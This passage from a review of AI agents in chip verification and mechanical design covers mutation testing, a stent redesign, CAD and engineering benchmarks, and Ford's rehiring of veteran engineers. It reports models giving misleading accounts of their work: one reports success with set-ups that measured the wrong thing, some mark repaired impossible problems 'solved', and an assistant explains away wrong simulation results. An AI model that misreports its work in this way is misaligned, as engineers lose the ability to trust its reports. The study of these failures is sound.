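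Weak tests are also common elsewhere. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, ran mutation tests on RTLLM, a public benchmark on which language models write chip designs. Of the 46 auditable sets of tests, 72 per cent caught fewer than 95 per cent of the planted faults, and three caught none. In two of those three, the missed faults included a reversed main output. All 60 sets of tests in Bhadra's own benchmark seemed at first to reach 95 per cent, but only 46 of them did after corrections. The drop was partly because some changes had been made only to reach the target.

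Mutation testing shows whether a test detects a change to the design, but not whether the test's expected answer was right. So it can't reveal a misreading that the design and its tests share, like the one about the gripper's sensor. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) also points out this risk. Public reference programs and NIST's published answers reduce the risk for encryption, but a factory machine has nothing like them.

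Random one-bit faults also don't resemble missing logic. One program in the project, which updates the card's stored software, came with tests that caught all 66 mutants. Two AI reviewers then found that its recovery procedure could not run after a failed start, which is when somebody would need it.

### Four flaws behind correct outputs

Agents also found four serious flaws that the second card had inherited from the first. Two were in the signature verifier, which skipped some of the checks that reject malformed signatures. No known-answer test had included a signature that only the skipped checks would have rejected.

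The other two flaws concerned key protection. The card encrypts its private keys before sending them to the host computer for storage. In one flaw, the encryption unit and the random-number generator could use the same hash circuit at once. In the other, the host could choose a number that the card should have chosen itself. Either flaw would have let malicious software on the host recover a private key. The card's outputs were still correct, so comparing them with the oracle could not have revealed either flaw.

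An eight-hour run on the first card completed 779,945 checks without a failure and exposed none of the four flaws. They also went undetected for the first 7 to 13 weeks of the second project. The verifier flaws were found when a review examined which of the verifier's checks NIST's test cases reached.

The team then measured how reliably AI reviewers find such flaws. Each session used a fresh copy of Claude Opus 5.5 that could read the hardware code but not the project's notes.

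| Code under review | Flaw | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|---|
| First design, flawed part named | each known flaw in that part | 54 of 54 |
| First design, whole, plain request | each key-protection flaw | 6 of 6 |
| First design, whole, plain request | missing format checks in verifier | 3 of 6 |
| First design, whole, plain request | unchecked numbers in verifier | 1 of 6 |
| New design, part named | planted verifier flaws | 20 of 20 |
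| New design, part named | planted key-protection flaws | 3 of 20 |

The 54 successful sessions took a median of six minutes each. When the request named the part to review, a plain request did as well as a detailed one, so telling the reviewer where to look mattered more than the wording of the request. But the team chose those parts because it already knew they were flawed. Also, agents running on the same model had originally found all four flaws, so the experiment can't show how many flaws this model never finds.

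Reviewing one part at a time can also cause false alarms. In 24 sessions on clean code, reviewers raised three, all about the same apparent flaw in how control of the hash circuit is transferred. The flaw was real within the code they had, but code elsewhere prevented the problem. This rate of false alarms is still low. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier system, MARVEL, that reported 51 security findings on a chip, 18 of them hallucinations.

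### Planted flaws and formal checks

The planted flaws were random one-line edits, such as a reversed comparison or a constant off by one. Reviewers found every planted flaw in the verifier but missed most of those in the key-protection code, even though the request named the right part.

Park and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. First, the original key-protection flaws were entire missing mechanisms, which may be easier to spot than one changed term. Second, the position of the comments may matter. Three of the four planted verifier flaws sat next to a comment stating the rule they broke, while in the key-protection code that comment was 13 to 59 lines away. If comment position is the reason, the reviewers were mostly comparing code with a nearby comment, and engineers could help them by writing each rule beside the line that enforces it.

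Formal checks flagged all the planted key-protection flaws. A formal check, the method used on the gripper program, covers every possible input instead of a sample. Someone must first state the property to check, which here was that two units never use the hash circuit at once. On the first design, the tool found a case where the random-number generator and the encryption unit were both using the circuit in the third clock cycle after a reset. On the corrected design, two separate programs proved that this can't happen, whatever the host sends.

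The script that planted the flaws kept a key-protection flaw only if a formal check failed on it, so the formal checks were certain to flag all four. For two of the four, the team had added the check specially for the experiment. The perfect score therefore doesn't measure how often formal checks detect flaws in general. It does show that an AI reviewer can read the right file and still miss a fault that a formal check catches every time, once someone has thought of the property to check.

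A proof also covers only the property being proved, and this one does not show that no secret leaks. A property can hold for trivial reasons, as *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) points out. For example, "every request gets a reply" is true of a circuit that never receives a request. To guard against this, the team ran another negative control in which it removed one condition from the corrected design. The proof then failed, as it should have.

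### The blank memory

Some faults appeared only when the team ran the real card. The design needs a table of constants in read-only memory, but the file containing them was missing from the list of files used to build the circuit, so the memory on the card contained only zeros. Every build still met its timing targets because a memory full of zeros is as fast as a correct one. About three and a half weeks later, the team first ran the six encryption operations on the card, and only four gave the right bytes.

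The project now checks after each build that every constant memory has been filled. The check takes no skill to run, but nobody thought of it until the card failed.

Another fault caused delays but no wrong answers, so a tester who checked only correctness would have missed it. All 484 known answers were correct, but the run took much longer than the agent had predicted. The host software was missing the card's "finished" signal and waiting up to 30 seconds before it looked again. After the repair, the whole run took 75 seconds.

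Problems of this kind were common on the first card, where Park and colleagues logged 232 tasks. The agents succeeded at 77 to 85 per cent of tasks in categories such as documentation and research, but only 50 to 53 per cent of those that involved fitting the circuit onto the chip or getting the card to run. Park and colleagues also recorded ten confident but wrong diagnoses. In one, the team blamed a driver for months, but the cause was a register on the card that kept an old value after a reset. About one transfer in 20 stalled, but the test software restarted it automatically, which hid the fault for weeks.

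Park and colleagues think hardware tasks failed more often because the evidence was not in any file the agent could read. This explanation fits the ten diagnoses well but is hard to prove from one project, especially because people judged the documents while the hardware had to match the oracle exactly. The second project could not test the idea because the team accepted 126 of its 129 units of work.

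### Reading output or designing checks?

One experienced operator ran the second project, decided its scope, answered the agents' questions and did all the physical work on the board. The logs record 19 hours of the operator's time over 15 weeks, with a median of five minutes per unit of work. The agents estimated these times and left out waiting and work between units, so the true figure is higher. Getting the board to run accounted for 32 per cent of the units but 58 per cent of the recorded minutes.

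The logs record no human edit in 82.2 per cent of the units. On the first card, people had corrected about half of the recorded work. The newer models, the existing code and the AI reviewers may all have contributed to the change, but the data are not enough to separate their effects.

Expert testing of this design mostly meant deciding what would count as evidence. An output had to match the oracle, a test had to be able to fail, and a design wasn't finished until it had run on the board. Agents wrote most of the individual checks, including the formal properties. The operator can't have tested the design mainly by reading it, because the agents wrote or changed 12,875 lines of hardware code, and 19 hours would have allowed about five seconds per line with no time for anything else.

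So far, this suggests that a small amount of expert time can achieve a lot when it is used for checks. But there was no comparison with a less experienced operator or with a team working without AI. The 19 hours also probably exclude the six months of earlier work on the first card and much of the thought that went into the workflow.

The division of labour was similar in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). A person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote the processor code and verified it.

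### A processor from 219 words

The company Verkor gave its agent system even less help during the work. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the system produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours from a 219-word brief. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes. The agent used a public simulator called Spike as the oracle. It ran programs on both Spike and its own design and compared every value they stored.

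This comparison exposed mistakes. In one early version, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The agent noticed that the third stored value differed from Spike's, traced the cause through the recorded signals, and proposed a fix.

Spike gives the right results but doesn't show whether a processor is fast enough. The brief therefore limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction to 1.5. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a correct but much slower design. It also once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, a confusion of hardware with software that was later corrected by the timing reports. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects must still guide such systems and that every requirement has to be measurable. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed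 a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that the processor exists only in simulation.

Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. Verkor rejected the objection, but its next project is a better answer to it. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a newer version spent 80 hours designing a chip for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory of language models. Google had announced the method only in March 2026, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it.

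This chip was harder to check because it rounds numbers differently from the software version, so their outputs could not match byte for byte. The agent had to investigate each difference and decide whether it was harmless rounding or a bug. Most were harmless, but one came from a formula that was too inaccurate. The same system designed a circuit for AES, an older encryption standard, and tested it with NIST's published answers and about 100,000 random inputs. Neither Verkor paper measures how many faults its tests would have missed. Krishna and colleagues say human review is the main bottleneck, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main limits on speed, power and area at the start.

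### Ordinary chip projects

Mutation testing is much older than AI agents. Chip engineers value it because other common measures show only that a test exercised part of a design, not that it would have caught an error there. In *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking*, Busch describes how the chipmaker Infineon uses it to judge whether a set of formal properties is complete enough for final approval.

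Even so, AI-built designs are competing with human-led projects, most of which let faults through. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 per cent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, and it warns that the survey does not establish a cause.

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which draws on the same 604 respondents, reports that 82.8 per cent use AI in verification beyond trials, though its definition of AI includes older kinds of machine learning. Only 9 per cent have integrated it broadly. Trust, data and existing tools are among the main barriers, but cost is not.

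The survey's organisers think failures increasingly come from interactions between parts that different teams checked separately. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block passed its tests and every formal property held. In some cases, nobody had stated the assumption that caused the failure until engineers switched on the first real chips.

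## Mechanical design: working parts, wrong set-ups and impossible briefs

Like chip designers, mechanical engineers simulate a part before anyone makes it. An engineer has to tell the software how the part is held, what pushes on it and what it is made of. If any of this is wrong, the software still produces an answer that looks normal.

A computer-aided design (CAD) model is a file that describes a part's exact shape. Engineers usually build one as a series of operations, such as drawing a circle, extending it into a cylinder and drilling a hole, with named dimensions that they can change later. The series can also be a program, so a language model can write it.

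Finite element analysis computes how a part deforms under load. The software divides the part into thousands of small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Each element acts like a spring whose stiffness depends on its shape and material. For small deformations, the software combines them into one large set of equations:

K × u = f

Here f lists the forces on the nodes, u lists how far each node moves, and K describes the stiffness of the whole part. The engineer chooses the forces, the material and the supports, which are the nodes that cannot move. The software solves for u, then calculates the strain (how much the material stretches relative to its length) and, from that, the stress (the force per unit area inside the material).

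### One beam, two kinds of support

Suppose a square steel bar, 40 millimetres thick, spans two metres and carries 1,000 newtons in the middle, about the weight of 100 kilograms. If stiff walls grip the bar and stop its ends from turning, it sags by PL³/(192EI). If the ends only rest on supports and can turn freely, it sags by PL³/(48EI). Here P is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of steel (200 gigapascals) and I is a measure of the bar's cross-section (2.13 × 10⁻⁷ m⁴).

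| | Ends fixed | Ends simply supported |
|---|---|---|
| Sag in the middle | 1.0 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Bending stress in the middle | 23 MPa | 47 MPa |
| Bending stress at the ends | 23 MPa | 0 |

An engineer who models fixed ends as simple supports therefore calculates four times the real sag. That might only lead to a heavier bar than necessary, but the model also shows no bending at the ends, where a weld would carry as much bending as the middle of the bar. Modelling simple supports as fixed ends is more dangerous, because it predicts a quarter of the real sag and half the real peak stress.

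Both calculations are correct, and smaller elements would only make each one more precise. Real connections usually lie in between, since a bolted bracket turns a little, and somebody has to know how much. Entering the wrong material has a similar effect. Using steel's stiffness for an aluminium bar would make the computed sag about a third of the real sag.

### A stent redesigned in fifteen simulations

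An AI agent can improve a complicated part if the set-up is sound. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. A stent is a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open. A balloon expands it inside the vessel, bending the struts at their corners, called crowns. Magnesium tolerates less strain than the metals in permanent stents, so the aim was to lower the strain in the crowns. The new design also had to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal.

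The agent could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model and had a budget of fifteen simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. Ordinary software built and simulated each design, and the agent analysed the results with its own programs. The agent lowered the objective, a high percentile of the crown strains, by 32 per cent, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for $19 of model calls. Rebuilding the same design and dividing it into new elements changed the score by only about 0.003. The industrial program Tosca lowered the objective by 10 per cent from the same start and with the same budget, though Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might get a better result from Tosca with a different set-up.

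The agent set 1,263 of the values at least once. It usually gave whole groups of crowns the same shape, so 27 to 40 numbers would be enough to describe most of its designs. Normally a person has to choose such groups before an optimiser can start.

Two side experiments show where the improvement came from. The simulation fixes the stent at three points, which artificially strains the crowns next to them. When the researchers gave the model the same numbers without saying what they represented, it moved a link away from one of those crowns, and the objective did not improve. When it knew that the part was a stent, it made the struts uniform and lowered the objective by 7.5 per cent. The agent also learned from the simulation, as the circuit designers' agents did. When the team secretly shuffled the results between crowns before a late round, the agent no longer aimed its corrections at the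 crowns under the most strain.

The simulation left out damage to the metal and crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. The team checked one design, an earlier one from trial sessions, in a more detailed model that includes both and takes up to 39 hours to run. That design had shown a gain of 25 per cent in the simpler model. In the detailed model, its crown strain was 14 per cent below the original's, and its most damaged spot had 63 per cent less damage at full expansion.

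The gain held in the detailed model but was smaller, and the model also revealed some drawbacks. More of the stent's metal exceeded the damage threshold (8.6 per cent, against 7.0), crimping took about 16 per cent more force, and facing crown tips touched when the stent was fully crimped. The design with the 32 per cent gain was not tested in the detailed model.

### Why a person wrote the set-up

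A person chose the stent's supports, loads, material, objective and limits. The wording of a limit can matter a great deal. In early trials, the model twice proposed a longer stent, which shortens by a smaller percentage of its length but is no better. The team therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

Tosca's run went beyond the range of the material data. The test data for the alloy stop at a strain of 0.177, and the simulation keeps the stress constant above that. Tosca was set to lower the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and it cut that stress by 39 per cent. But the strain next to those surfaces rose to 0.47. Tosca's target did not include that region, and the stress there could not reveal the increase because the simulation kept it constant.

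In a separate test, Starostina and colleagues asked six models to write the whole set-up for a much simpler problem, designing a bar that stretches as little as possible when pulled. The known best answer is a bar of uniform width. Five of the models produced a working set-up in ten of eleven sessions.

The sixth, Qwen 3.5, managed it in one of nine. In five of the others, its first simulation never ran, partly because of a fault in how it received error messages. In the remaining three, it reported success with a set-up that ran but measured something else. One set-up used a material that springs back instead of deforming permanently, another applied no pulling force, and the third produced no strain.

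Starostina and colleagues give this as the reason for leaving the set-up to humans. That is a sensible precaution for a stent, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. But all three false successes came from one weaker model, and the test gives little evidence of how the stronger models would do on a difficult set-up.

A longer case study suggests that better models also make mistakes on harder problems. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude models from early 2026 to simulate the growth of graphene in a furnace tube. The gas entered the simulated tube at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and this error remained through 13 further prompts. In another version, the graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast because of several errors, including a missing term that slows growth as the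 surface fills up. The assistant gave plausible physical explanations for the wrong results through three revisions.

Chiang and He call a simulation like this a "false summit", because it runs properly and looks right to anyone who doesn't know the physics. They relied on hand calculations and simple cases instead of the assistant's explanations. For example, one error made methane seem to disappear along the tube as it would in a real reaction. Running the simulation with the reaction switched off exposes the error, because nothing should then use up the methane.

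### Parts that look right

An AI-generated part can fail basic checks before anyone simulates it. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on writing CAD programs for 300 parts from a written brief and pictures. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 (43 per cent) produced a valid solid. Only 432 (18 per cent) also met the measurable requirements, such as correct dimensions, the right number of holes and walls at least a millimetre thick.

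The benchmark then changes a named dimension to see whether the rest of the part responds correctly. In one program, changing the radius of a flange also moved the ring of bolt holes and the base of a cone. Every version was a solid that the software could simulate, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals in the generated part and 1.15 in the reference part. The bolt holes would also no longer line up with those in the part the flange bolts to.

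Singh and colleagues attempted 1,809 stress simulations, some on different sizes of the same part. The solver failed in only five. Another 573 attempts stopped before the solver ran, because the software could not divide the part into elements or find where to apply the loads and supports. In 554 more, the simulation finished but the part broke an engineering limit or behaved differently from the reference, so a completed simulation is weak evidence that a part works.

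Models edited existing parts more successfully than they created new ones, as long as the part's features were independent. In one set of parts, 247 of 248 edits succeeded when the part was a single simple body, but only 40 to 46 per cent succeeded when it had been built with joins, cuts or several bodies. Models were also often wrong about how parts fit together. They ranked the correct pair of surfaces first in 542 of 960 attempts, but also described the joint correctly in only 143 of those 542.

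These models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt each, without tools. They are well behind the current models, so their scores are probably out of date, but the checks are still useful. The study was also missing some knowledge, because the source files often don't record what a part was for or what loads it had to carry. The team had to assign its own loads.

### Whole assignments from practising engineers

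The best evidence on how current models handle complete jobs comes from Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (*PLE*; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 85 electrical, civil, structural and mechanical tasks. Practising engineers wrote 44 of them from start to finish. In one, a colleague wants part of a cost estimate checked against the drawings before it goes to an outside broker. The agent has to find the right sheets among dozens of project files, correct the quantities and write a memo with the new total.

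The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, scored 50.6 per cent overall and 40.5 per cent on mechanical tasks, which include choosing cooling towers, pumps and piping. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3 per cent overall at about half the cost. On the tasks that engineers wrote, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.1 per cent, which is the share of weighted criteria it met, not the share of tasks it finished.

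AI agents built the other 41 tasks from engineers' briefs, and experts then checked them. Most of these use a formula:

score = 0.4 × *p* + 0.6 × *G* × *O*

Here *p* is the share of all requirements met. *G* is 1 if the design meets every essential requirement, meaning those for safety and feasibility, and 0 otherwise. *O* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the design is than a basic one that meets the rules, usually in cost. Opus 5.5's designs met 91 per cent of their requirements on average, but only 41.3 per cent of the designs met every essential one. A design that meets 91 per cent but misses one essential requirement scores 0.36, however cheap it is. This seems harsh but fair, because a low price does not make up for a cable that overheats.

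These low scores provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, because most of the requirements are in the project files. They also don't show what share of ordinary engineering work an agent can do, because the team kept making the agent-built tasks harder until an earlier Claude model no longer did well on them.

### Problems with no answer

Sometimes the brief itself is wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation described cannot exist. For example, a beam carries more than its collapse load, or a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million.

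The test covered 14 models from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services. The models had no tools and no warning that a problem might be flawed, and had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems in the first round. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three.

Together, three other recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw but still ended with "solved". In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem instead of the original. Six of these replies mentioned the correction in the field for the model's reasons. The other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text, where a program that reads just the structured answer would miss it.

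Eight of the 12 came from one type of problem, in which a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. In one example, heavy loads near the right end must lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but according to the brief, a gauge there shows it moving down by 2.84 millimetres. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge, gave the answer for a lifted end and marked the problem "solved". This would be a poor choice on a real site, where somebody should go and check, because the gauge may be right and the assumptions about the bed wrong.

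Older models had more trouble recognising the flaw. On the same problem, Sonnet 5 wrote that the gauge "directly confirms" that the end stayed down. It made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion in 14 of its 30 impossible problems.

The reporting failure may come partly from the answer options, since "cannot solve" is an odd label for a problem that a model has just repaired. About a day later, Yang and Wang retested four Claude models. One version of the prompt replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

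| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

The new wording had a large effect, but it also led three of the models to solve fewer valid problems. It may have prompted the models to look for flaws as well as report them. Opus 5's result with the old wording is also puzzling, because the model had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs. A team that relies on a model to reject bad briefs should therefore test it repeatedly. AI raters judged whether each reply showed that the model had noticed the flaw, and no human expert has checked their labels.

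### Which failures an expert's test would catch

Fable 5.1 had detected the contradiction but reported it badly when it marked the repaired problem "solved". Recalculating the answer would not reveal the misleading status, because the numbers in all 11 repaired replies were right for the corrected problem. An engineer who reads the whole reply would notice it at once. A team can also keep a few impossible problems with flaws confirmed by an expert, and automatically check whether the model rejects them in its status.

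Qwen 3.5's false successes were probably a different kind of failure, since the model seems not to have detected that its set-ups measured the wrong thing. The same is true of the flange and the missing growth term. These are failures of knowledge or checking, so asking a model to be more honest would not fix them. An expert could catch most of them by testing a case with a known answer, such as a bar of uniform width, or by changing one dimension and measuring the others.

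Models' own tests often miss such errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong finite element code. According to AI judges, 73 per cent of the runs had tests that covered too little, and 70 per cent relied on general consistency checks. In 28.5 per cent, the tests contained the same error as the code.

The beam shows why a general check is not enough. Both versions pass the standard check that the forces balance, because each end carries 500 newtons whether the ends are fixed or simply supported.

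Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, found the same problem in simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Some simulations passed every physics check but did not match the user's request. In one early case, a model rewrote an input file to remove some warnings and also removed the instruction that drives the calculation, so the program finished without simulating any time. Taverniers and colleagues now use ordinary software to compare the set-up with the request, including the injection rate and stopping time.

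A second model can also do some of this checking. In Hamdi and colleagues' single-attempt trials, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best code writer, with 87.1 per cent of its programs correct, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. For GPT-6 Astra's tests, the figure was 82.6 per cent. When the team had one model write the code and the other test it without seeing the source, the best result was an estimated 88.8 per cent chance of three correct programs in three attempts. The highest figure for a single agent was 78.8 per cent, though neither model was in that comparison.

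But both agents worked from the same specification, so they could share a wrong assumption, as happened with the gripper program and its checks. Anyone who doubts that the beam's ends are fixed can hang 100 kilograms from its middle and measure whether it sags by one millimetre, as it would with fixed ends, or by four.

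## Ford's veteran engineers, and ways to record what experts know

A company can ask an experienced engineer to check a design only if it still employs one. In June 2026, Ford told reporters that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its automated quality systems fell short of expectations. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that some were former employees and others came from suppliers.

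The number of veterans Ford brought back is less certain than the headlines suggest. In its announcement, Ford (2026) gave the number as "roughly 300". In a later statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company gave a figure of more than 350 but said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of the veterans may never have left.

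### What the veterans do

The veterans have no daily production duties. They run compulsory weekly design reviews, where they look for possible part failures before the plans reach a factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). The Next Web (2026) reports that they also rebuilt the systems that supply the AI tools with training data.

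Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements". He also said it had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. According to AfroTech, citing the BBC, Poon admitted that engineers had left before anyone used their insights to train the tools.

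According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI, and the AI systems were to blame for 94 recalls. Poon's quoted remarks support neither claim. He said that people left and that the tools lacked their knowledge, which doesn't mean the tools replaced them.

These were company systems, and Ford has not said whether any of them were language models. The case is therefore an example of a company failing to capture expertise, and it provides little evidence about the limits of public text. Ford also had plenty of private text, since design requirements are written documents.

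Such documents can leave out problems that a veteran would notice. Suppose the requirements for a coolant hose give its temperature, pressure and minimum bend radius. A veteran sees on the drawing that the hose passes close to a bracket, and remembers an earlier model in which engine vibration wore through a hose in the same position after three winters. The new hose meets every written requirement, so a tool that has only the requirements will approve it.

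### Did the veterans fix the cars?

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey, which asked 78,514 people about problems in their first 90 days with a new car and added repair data from dealers (JD Power, 2026). Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry-wide figure fell from 192 to 175, so the general trend would account for about 17 of Ford's 41-point improvement, leaving roughly 24 unexplained.

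The survey is also a poor measure of the problems the veterans were hired to prevent. It counts annoyances as well as defects, and better cupholders contributed more to the industry's improvement than any other change. It also covers only the first 90 days, so it would miss a hose that wears through after three winters.

Ford gives several other reasons for the improvement. It merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and brought suppliers into the design process earlier. Ford credits better software for its biggest gain in the survey, which was in infotainment, the screens and software for music and navigation. The Next Web reports that a new 40-person team there added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests. Hardware veterans probably contributed little to that gain.

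Ford also credits AI on the assembly line, including a system that uses ordinary smartphones to check that hoses and electrical connectors are properly attached, and alerts the operator if they aren't. It has more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. This is compatible with Poon's complaint about AI, because the system can compare a connector with thousands of good ones, whereas a design tool has to predict how a part will fail. Ford has not said exactly which tools fell short, but this difference may explain why it is both expanding its use of AI and hiring veterans.

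The recall figures look much worse than the survey. Ford set a record in 2025 with 153 recalls covering 12.9 million vehicles, according to The News International's *Ford major move to cut engine recalls* (2026). *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* (Kalmowitz, December 2026) reports 249 recalls covering 28 million vehicles over two years. If those years are 2025 and 2026, Ford's 2026 recalls were fewer (about 96) but covered more vehicles (about 15 million).

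That isn't good evidence against the veterans either, because most recalled cars are too old to have benefited from their reviews. In an earnings call transcribed by Equibles, Ford said that recalls peak when a car is three to five years old. It also described engine and transmission tests up to seven times longer than before, which could also explain any future improvement. There are already signs of lower costs. In *Ford Earnings*, an analyst's note for Morningstar, Whiston (2026) says Ford is doing a good job on the warranty and material costs it can control.

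The veterans may well have helped, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much. Ford could make one quite cheaply by running its automated tools on a set of designs, recording what they flag, and then counting the further faults that the weekly reviews find. A few years later, warranty claims would show which of those faults mattered.

### Asking the experts

The oldest way to record expertise is to interview the people who have it, which researchers call knowledge elicitation. In one common form, cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes an expert through a task, asks what they noticed and decided at each step, and turns the answers into a procedure. A company can then put the procedure into a model's instructions, as ABB did after interviewing control engineers about how to combine its function blocks.

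Interviews take a lot of skilled people's time. *Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Elicitation in Industry 5.0*, a literature review about manufacturing, suggests that language models could interview machine operators and add their answers to a knowledge base. It identifies getting operators to talk willingly to such a system as one of the main difficulties.

Experts still leave things out when the interviewer is cheaper. The veteran in the hose example might list temperature, pressure and bends when asked how to review a cooling system, and never mention brackets, but would probably point to the bracket within seconds of seeing the drawing. Interviewers should therefore bring real designs, including some that failed, and ask the expert to find the faults. This works for knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, and much less well for manual skills.

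### Searching the company's documents

Companies can also give a model access to their manuals, design rules and old fault reports. In retrieval, software searches these files for passages related to the task and adds them to the model's prompt. The model doesn't change, so once an engineer corrects a document, the next answer can use the correction. The experiment with Mitsubishi's manuals shows how well this can work when the documents contain the answer.

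A ten-year-old warranty report might contain the answer for the hose. But a model checking temperature and pressure will search for the words "temperature" and "pressure", so it could miss the report if it is filed under the old car's name and says only "chafed line, left side". Attaching the report to the part, as PRAXIS attached project conventions to the code, would help because the report would then appear whenever someone opened a drawing of a similar part.

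Old documents can also mislead. A design rule may stay in the files long after engineers have stopped following it, and the model can't reliably detect this unless someone marks the rule as withdrawn. Someone with practical knowledge therefore has to maintain the collection, and people budgeting for a search tool can easily overlook that work.

### Paying experts for examples and grading rules

AI developers also pay specialists to produce training material. An expert may write a task with an example of a good answer, compare two answers, or list what a good answer must contain (often called a rubric). During post-training, a second model can use the rubric to score thousands of answers. One rule for the hose might be "Reject any layout in which a hose can touch a bracket when the engine moves."

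This is expensive for difficult work. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the maintainers' time for Cognition's first FrontierCode benchmark would have cost more than $4,000 per task. Training usually needs many more tasks than a benchmark, which only measures models. Simple judgments cost much less. In the tutoring study described below, eight experienced tutors rated 20 or 40 short replies each, for $360 in total.

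A rubric also contains only what its author thought to write. Researchers in the same study adopted an earlier definition of a "useful" reply to a pupil's mistake, found that it did not explicitly penalise a tutor for giving away the answer, and added a sentence to fix this. Any teacher knows not to give away the answer, which is probably why nobody had written it down. A model trained against the original definition could have learned to give away answers and still scored well.

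Hired experts also usually can't share their employers' secrets. An engineer may write a general rule about hoses, but the details of a particular failed car often belong to the company that made it. So expert data can cover what nobody bothered to write down, but companies must supply much of the private knowledge themselves.

### Learning from what experts did

A model can also study experts' decisions and write down the rules they seem to follow. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using 700 online conversations with pupils in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had later written what they would have said instead.

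In one of the conversations, a pupil said that someone who has four cookies and eats three has ten left. The novice replied, "That was a good try", and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used these steps as the experts' own explanation. They gave 320 of the conversations, with both the novices' and the experts' replies, to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. In other versions, GPT-4o had no conversations to learn from, or had to fit its answer into three steps.

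In the first test, GPT-4o used each version of the guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring read one version, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' average shortfall against experts |
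|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From conversations, in any format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

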